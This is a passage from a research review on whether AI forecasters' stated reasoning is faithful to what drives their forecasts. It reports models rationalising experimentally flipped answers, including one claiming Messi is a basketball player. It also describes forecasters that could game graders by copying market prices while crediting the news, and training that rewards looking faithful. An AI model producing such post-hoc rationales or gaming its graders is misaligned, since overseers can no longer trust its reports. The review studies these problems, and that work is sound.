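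Experimenters who change a model's answer directly know what caused the new answer, so they can compare that cause with the model's rationale. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found directions in the internal states of five small models that predicted their yes-or-no answers before any reasoning. They then pushed the models towards the opposite answer, which flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions. In one example, a model defended its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the written premises stayed true but no longer supported the conclusion. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, flipped 7–79% of models' decisions about whether to use a tool, depending on the model and the test, and the models often rationalised the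 new decision in their reasoning.

These rationales are clearly unfaithful, because the experimenters' intervention changed the answer and the text gave another reason. The rationales show what models can do under intervention, which may differ from what they normally do. Cox and colleagues also kept intervening while the models wrote their final answers, so part of the effect may have come from directly favouring one answer word. They had little success flipping the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

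### Moving a single fact between runs

An experimenter who wants to learn which fact a forecast rests on has to change the activations that carry that fact. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying activations from the first run into the second changes the answer from Rome to Paris, those activations were enough to produce the Paris answer in the second run.

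In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used patching to test individual steps of written reasoning. The models solved puzzles by following a chain of two to six invented facts and writing out each step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then replaced the activations for one step with those from a run where that step had a different result. The different result implied a specific new answer, which Qwen3-4B gave in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they patched a random position. When they edited the text of the step instead, the model gave the implied answer in 88.2% of cases. They conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its written steps.

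Some of that gap probably comes from the patching itself. Patching the underlying fact in the prompt, which the model needed to solve the puzzle, changed the answer as expected only 83% of the time. There is clearer evidence that the smaller Qwen3-1.7B doesn't rely on some of the steps it writes. Patching changed its answer as expected 68% of the time on two-step puzzles but only 30% on six-step puzzles, while the rate for editing the text stayed 9 to 19 points higher.

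The same method could test the rate-cut forecast. The experimenter would run the forecaster once on documents where inflation falls and once on documents where it rises, then copy the activations for the inflation figure from the second run into the first. If the forecast dropped from 0.70 towards 0.35, that would show it depends on that figure. Patching only the sentence about inflation in the rationale would show whether the written reason also helped to produce the forecast. If only the patch to the documents changed the forecast, the written reason would not have helped to produce it, but could still correctly describe what did.

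Patching requires access to the model's weights, which outside researchers don't have for most leading models. It also has the same problem with redundant evidence as deletion does. If either inflation or retail sales is enough to produce the 0.70 forecast, patching the retail figures alone will leave the forecast unchanged, whether or not the model was using them.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) describe measurements that might distinguish the two. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, in the small model Pythia-410M. In one task, the model read sixteen short reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and judged which state had more support. The researchers had selected eight heads using strings of symbols. Switching these off lowered accuracy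 by 8.2 percentage points, while switching off random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. The researchers could not tell whether the selected heads weighed the reports or helped produce the yes-or-no answer.

They also estimated how much each head adds directly to the log-odds of one answer over another. If an experimenter could find the heads that carry the retail figures in a forecaster, a contribution from those heads in the original run would be evidence that the forecaster was already using retail sales. A contribution that appeared only after the inflation figure was removed would suggest a backup. But later layers can amplify or cancel what a head adds, so the experimenter would also need to patch those heads in runs without the inflation figure to confirm that they can change the forecast.

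## Whether the tests track accuracy and survive training

People who test whether a forecaster is consistent, or whether its numbers follow its evidence, often hope to learn how far to trust forecasts that nobody can score yet. The tests can show this only if forecasters that do well on them are also more accurate. Paleka and colleagues looked for this link on questions that had already resolved, comparing how badly forecasters violated each check with how high their Brier scores were. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The figures below measure violations by the profit a trader could guarantee from them.

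| Check | Metaculus and Manifold questions | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the largest of 40 correlations (ten checks on two sets of questions, with two measures of violation). There were also few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues used eight models released by 2024, run with and without a chain of thought, and left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25. If a dozen remained, the 95% interval would run from about 0.73 to 0.98 around 0.92, and from about −0.77 to 0.27 around −0.36. The real uncertainty is larger,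 because two versions of one model are hardly independent. The negative correlation for Negation could easily be chance. The correlations for Cond and CondCond are harder to dismiss, since they were at least 0.69 on both sets of questions and both measures.

General ability explains part of the link, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets. The combined checks had higher correlations, 0.62 and 0.49, but there were too few forecasters to tell whether the checks predict accuracy better than MMLU does.

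Hedging may explain why Cond tracked accuracy so much better than Negation. A forecaster that answers near 0.5 whenever it is unsure will do well on Negation and have a Brier score near 0.25. It will do badly on Cond, which requires F(P) × F(Q given P) to equal F(P and Q), because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Such forecasters would therefore weaken the correlation for Negation and strengthen it for Cond.

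Large differences in consistency can also go with small differences in accuracy, as in Andrews and Sarkar's stock experiment. But the next day's stock return is very hard to predict, so even an excellent forecaster could have been only slightly more accurate than the others.

### Faithful reasoning and right answers

The evidence for a link between faithfulness and accuracy is weaker. Han and colleagues compared the two across combinations of model and task in their experiment with inserted flawed arguments. After adjusting for some models and tasks scoring higher overall, they found a correlation of 0.09 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31). A modest link is still possible, and their test makes one harder to find because a model that faithfully follows a flawed argument reaches a wrong answer, and so counts as faithful but inaccurate. None of their tasks involved forecasting.

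In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 forecasting runs by leading AI agents on 30 open Polymarket questions and recorded errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. Runs with errors picked the right outcome about as often as runs without. The sample was too small to detect a modest advantage for sound reasoning. If 70% of forecasts were right and half the runs contained errors, the two groups would have to differ by about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, even if all 150 runs were independent, which they were not, because each question had five runs on average.

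Measuring accuracy can also miss a serious fault in how a forecaster handles evidence. False reports, like those in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, can change forecasts without changing their average accuracy, because a false report sometimes pushes a forecast towards the actual outcome.

### Scoring the evidence and the causal account separately

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, avoid using one measure as a stand-in for another. Their benchmark contains 345 resolved questions. A forecaster answers each as if on an earlier date, with access only to articles published before then, and receives three scores:

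- **Outcome.** Whether its answer was right, and how good its probability was.
- **Evidence.** The share of its sources that also appear in a collection of relevant articles that an AI agent assembled after the question resolved.
- **Causal account.** The share of the five most influential events, as judged in hindsight, that appear in the forecaster's own graph of causes with roughly the right date.

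Chi and colleagues ran six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 120 of the questions. For each model they excluded questions that opened before its knowledge cutoff. Without search, GPT-5.4 got 69.2% right before this exclusion and 52.7% after it, so a good part of its apparent skill was probably memory. The averages over all six models were:

| Setting | Right answers | Sources relevant in hindsight | Key events recovered |
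|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge only | 58.7% | – | – |
| Causal graph, no search | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
| Search up to the forecast date | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Search and causal graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| Search and causal graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| Live web search | 88.8% | – | 10.5% |

Searching helped far more than building a causal graph. Models that did both gave a fuller causal account than models that built a graph without searching, but they got fewer answers right than models that only searched. Models that searched the live web got the most answers right but recovered fewer key events than models whose search ended the day before resolution. The questions had already resolved, so models searching the live web could presumably find the result and had little need to work out its causes.

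When models used both search and a graph, 62.6% of the sources behind right answers were relevant in hindsight, compared with 48.0% behind wrong ones. Without the graph, the figures were 63.7% and 61.5%. Some of the larger gap may come from the scoring, because the agent assembles its collection to explain what happened. Suppose the central bank leaves its rate unchanged in June. The collection will probably focus on reasons for caution, and a forecaster that gave a cut a 0.70 probability and cited falling inflation may lose marks for evidence that was relevant at the time. The reference graphs also contain mistakes. Human annotators accepted 68% of the 492 events they reviewed and rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that did not support the event.

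None of the three scores measures faithfulness. A forecaster that copied a market price and then wrote a well-sourced account of the causes could do well on all three.

### Correcting a forecaster until it is consistent

A test usually becomes less informative once developers train a system to pass it, because the easiest way to pass may be a trick, such as answering 0.5 to every question.

Paleka and colleagues tried a less crude way to improve consistency. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, writes a logically linked one, and gets forecasts on both from an ordinary forecaster. It then treats the two forecasts as market prices, calculates the consistent prices a trader would move them to, and reports the new price for the original question as its forecast.

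This doesn't guarantee consistency even on the check used for the correction. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 for a paraphrase of that paraphrase. Correcting the original against the first paraphrase gives about 0.55, and correcting the first paraphrase against the second gives about 0.65, so the two forecasts are still about 0.1 apart. Repeating the procedure can help, so Paleka and colleagues applied it up to four times to forecasts from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

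The corrected forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the researchers had used to correct them, most of all on Negation. Correcting for Negation and Paraphrase together improved consistency on both. Accuracy and consistency on other checks did not reliably improve. So although consistency correlates with accuracy, making a forecaster more consistent will not necessarily make it more accurate. The procedure only adjusts the forecaster's existing numbers, without adding information about the world. Yuan and colleagues' reconciling model did improve accuracy, but mostly when its input also included the reasoning behind the forecasts.

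### A faithful forecaster that exaggerates

Training on edited evidence could cause similar trouble. If developers reward a forecaster according to how far its probability moves when they reverse a fact it cites, it can learn to rely too heavily on whatever it cites. This can happen even though the forecaster receives the two versions in separate runs and so cannot detect the edit and react to it. In the rate-cut example, it might give 0.95 if inflation falls and 0.05 if inflation rises, when the right probabilities are 0.70 and 0.35.

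This forecaster would pass most of the tests. Its forecast moves in the right direction and much further than after a placebo edit. If it gives 0.56 when it has no inflation figure, its forecasts also satisfy the ExpEvidence rule, because 0.57 × 0.95 + 0.43 × 0.05 = 0.56. Its rationale might be that inflation will decide the outcome. That is a faithful account of how it forecasts, and it would help a reader predict how the forecaster will react to new figures.

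It is still a bad forecaster. Over many such questions, its average Brier score would be 0.29, compared with 0.22 for the forecaster that gives 0.70 and 0.35. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. After about 50 resolved questions, the gap between 0.29 and 0.22 would typically be twice its standard error, so scoring its forecasts would reveal the exaggeration fairly quickly.

A forecaster could also learn to cite only the fact that most affects its forecast. That fact would pass a deletion test, but the forecaster would have left out other facts that also affected the forecast, such as a bond-price report. Editing uncited facts would reveal the omission, as would Matton and colleagues' method, which compares each fact's effect with how often the explanations mention it.

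### Rewarding dependence on written steps

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, trained models on something close to a perturbation test. They replaced one step of a model's written reasoning with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue from there, and measured

score = log p(original answer | original reasoning) − log p(original answer | altered reasoning).

A score of 3 means the change made the original answer about 20 times less probable. Swaroop and colleagues kept altered traces with scores between 0.5 and 8, reasoning that lower scores usually meant the model had ignored the change and higher scores usually meant its text had become incoherent. They then trained the model on what it had written after the inserted fact, giving more weight to higher-scoring traces. They added the correct answer to some traces to protect accuracy.

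Swaroop and colleagues trained three small models from Mistral and Alibaba and tested them on arithmetic and general reasoning. The comparison models had learned only from correct answers. On the arithmetic set GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.58 to 1.33 and its accuracy fell from 90% to 87%. They report no significant loss of accuracy for any model, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on the same set fell from 50% to 41%, and the error ranges do not overlap.

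The results were much worse when the researchers gave no weight to correct answers. Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score on GSM8K rose to 3.14, the highest of any version of the model, but its accuracy fell to 39%. The model had probably learned to be easily disrupted.

A low score is not always a fault, either. In one example from Swaroop and colleagues, the question explains that happy hardcore is a genre of dance music and that funerals are sombre, then asks whether playing this music at a funeral would be unusual. Replacing steps in the untrained model's reasoning did not change its answer, which they take as a sign that the answer was predetermined. But the question contains every fact the model needs. A careful reader who found an irrelevant sentence in their notes would go back to the question and give the same answer. A forecaster trained this way might learn to abandon a sound forecast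 after one stray sentence, even with the inflation report still in its prompt.

Swaroop and colleagues also used two measures they had not trained on, one that keeps the later steps fixed and one that cuts the reasoning short. All three models improved on both. This is some evidence against narrow overfitting, but both measures also give a higher score when damaging the written reasoning makes the answer less probable. Editing the documents, paired with a placebo edit, would be a more independent test. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model trained with their method could appear more faithful than it is.

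### Rewarding correct answers

Developers tend to reward models for reaching the right answer and pay little attention to whether the reasoning produced it. Han and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models at different stages of training. In one stage, the models imitated worked examples, and in another, reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation lowered the share of faithful outputs from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B.

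Reinforcement learning alone does not seem to be the cause. A version of MiMo trained that way without the imitation stage scored 59%, the same as the model before either kind of training. Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards ignore whether the reasoning supports the answer. To check this, they applied a published reward for reasoning steps to outputs from four DeepSeek models. Incoherent outputs earned slightly more on average than coherent ones (0.67 against 0.63), although the reverse was true for the two larger models. The study covered only two families of small models and no forecasting tasks, so it gives developers of forecasters a reason for caution but does not show that forecasters have this problem.

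Unlike rewarding right answers, rewarding a forecaster for its Brier score penalizes exaggerated probabilities. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary detail of the training can undo this benefit. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

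Suppose the true probability of a cut is 0.70 and the model's answers scatter narrowly around it. A small change in the forecast p changes its Brier score by 2(1 − p) = 0.6 times as much if the bank cuts, and by 2p = 1.4 times as much if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so cases with a cut count 1.4/0.6 = 2.33 times as much as they should, relative to cases without one. The true odds of a cut are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, but the model learns as though they were 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. The distortion grows as the forecasts rise, pushing them higher still.

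Ye, Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the distortion can also take other forms. In their experiments, the division made probabilities too extreme and worsened Brier scores, but the share of right answers stayed about the same, so tracking that share alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Rewarding updates that look proportionate

A developer who doesn't want to wait for outcomes can have another model grade the forecaster's work. Chai and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. Their grader, GLM-5.2, isn't told how the question resolved. It marks each stage of the research from 0 to 2 on 15 items, one of which is whether the change from the previous probability is proportional to the new evidence. Keeping the same forecast can earn full marks if nothing important has changed. The reward is the average mark, scaled to between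 0 and 1, or −1 if the forecaster fabricates a fact or commits another serious violation. The item on proportional updates can therefore add at most 0.067 to the reward.

The best trained version had a Brier score of 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.198 for the original model. On 126 Polymarket questions, it improved from 0.221 to 0.147, close to the market's 0.134. The grading does not explain all of the improvement, because this version also worked differently. It regularly condensed its findings into a notebook and cleared the rest from its context, which it had first learned to do from examples. When the researchers applied the same grading and learning algorithm to the model in its usual setup, its ForecastBench score hardly changed, at 0.197, and its Polymarket score worsened to 0.238.

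The grading also did not reliably produce updates of the right size. On ForecastBench, a version trained with a different algorithm raised its average confidence from 69.8% to 74.9% between its first and last notebook entries, but its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

The grader, like any other reader of a rationale, also cannot tell which evidence actually produced the forecast. One question was whether a character would say "Leprechaun" in an episode of a television series. The forecaster began at 0.04 because the word is uncommon, then learned that a central character is half leprechaun and that the market price for yes was high. It raised its forecast to 0.94, and the event happened. A grader can judge that the character's ancestry justifies a large increase, but it cannot tell from the text whether the ancestry or the market price caused it. A forecaster trained on such grades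 could learn to copy the market and present the increase as a response to the news.

### Checks that are harder to game

Keeping some tests out of training is the simplest protection. The ArbitrageForecaster did much better on the checks used to correct it, but improved little on other checks or when scored against real outcomes. A single average can also hide a decline, as it did when the model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* got worse on the opposites test.

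Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing a few checks at random for each training question, or having a second model write checks that it expects the forecaster to fail. Developers could do the same with edits to evidence, picking a fact at random from the documents, whether or not the rationale cites it, and sometimes making a placebo edit instead. One edit per question may be enough for training, because the noise in single forecasts largely averages out over thousands of questions, but the process would still take a long time. Swaroop and colleagues needed about 24 hours to prepare data from 1,000 prompts for each of their two larger models, which are small by current standards.

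Even when the edits are random, developers still have to decide what to reward. Rewarding a forecaster for changing its forecast encourages it to exaggerate the change, and when an experimenter reverses a fact, there is no real outcome to score the new forecast against. When the experimenter removes a fact instead, the real outcome still applies, because the bank's decision in June is the same whether or not the forecaster has read the inflation report. Developers can therefore score forecasts made with and without the report against that decision to see whether the report helped.

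A forecaster can react to a report without becoming more accurate. The inflation report improves the average Brier score from 0.25 to 0.22 for the forecaster that gives 0.70 after a fall in inflation, 0.35 after a rise and 0.55 without the figure. It worsens the score from 0.25 to 0.29 for the forecaster that gives 0.95 after a fall and 0.05 after a rise. Articles also worsened the Brier score of Lu and Zhang's forecaster.

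Ye, Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with whole sets of articles. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from Z.ai, to search for evidence and forecast the same event on several dates, rewarding it for its Brier score and for following the required format. Their Brier score covers questions with several possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. They then stored the articles that the trained and untrained versions found, and gave them to four models that could not search.

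| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles the untrained version found | Articles the trained version found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model did better with articles, and slightly better with those found by the trained version of GLM-4.5-Air than with those found by the untrained version. Training also helped GLM-4.5-Air gain more from the same articles. The articles found by the untrained version improved the trained version's score by 0.123 and the untrained version's by 0.099. With those articles, the trained version scored 0.060 better than the untrained version, but it was already 0.035 better with no articles at all. Most of its improvement in setting probabilities therefore did not depend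 on the articles, and a comparison of overall accuracy would not have revealed this.

Applying the method to a single fact takes more data. If the inflation report improves the average score by 0.03, developers need about 120 resolved questions of the same kind before the gain is typically twice its standard error. They can collect that many questions about next month's events, but not about events decades away. For distant events, they can only measure how a forecaster uses evidence on questions that resolve sooner, and those habits may not carry over.
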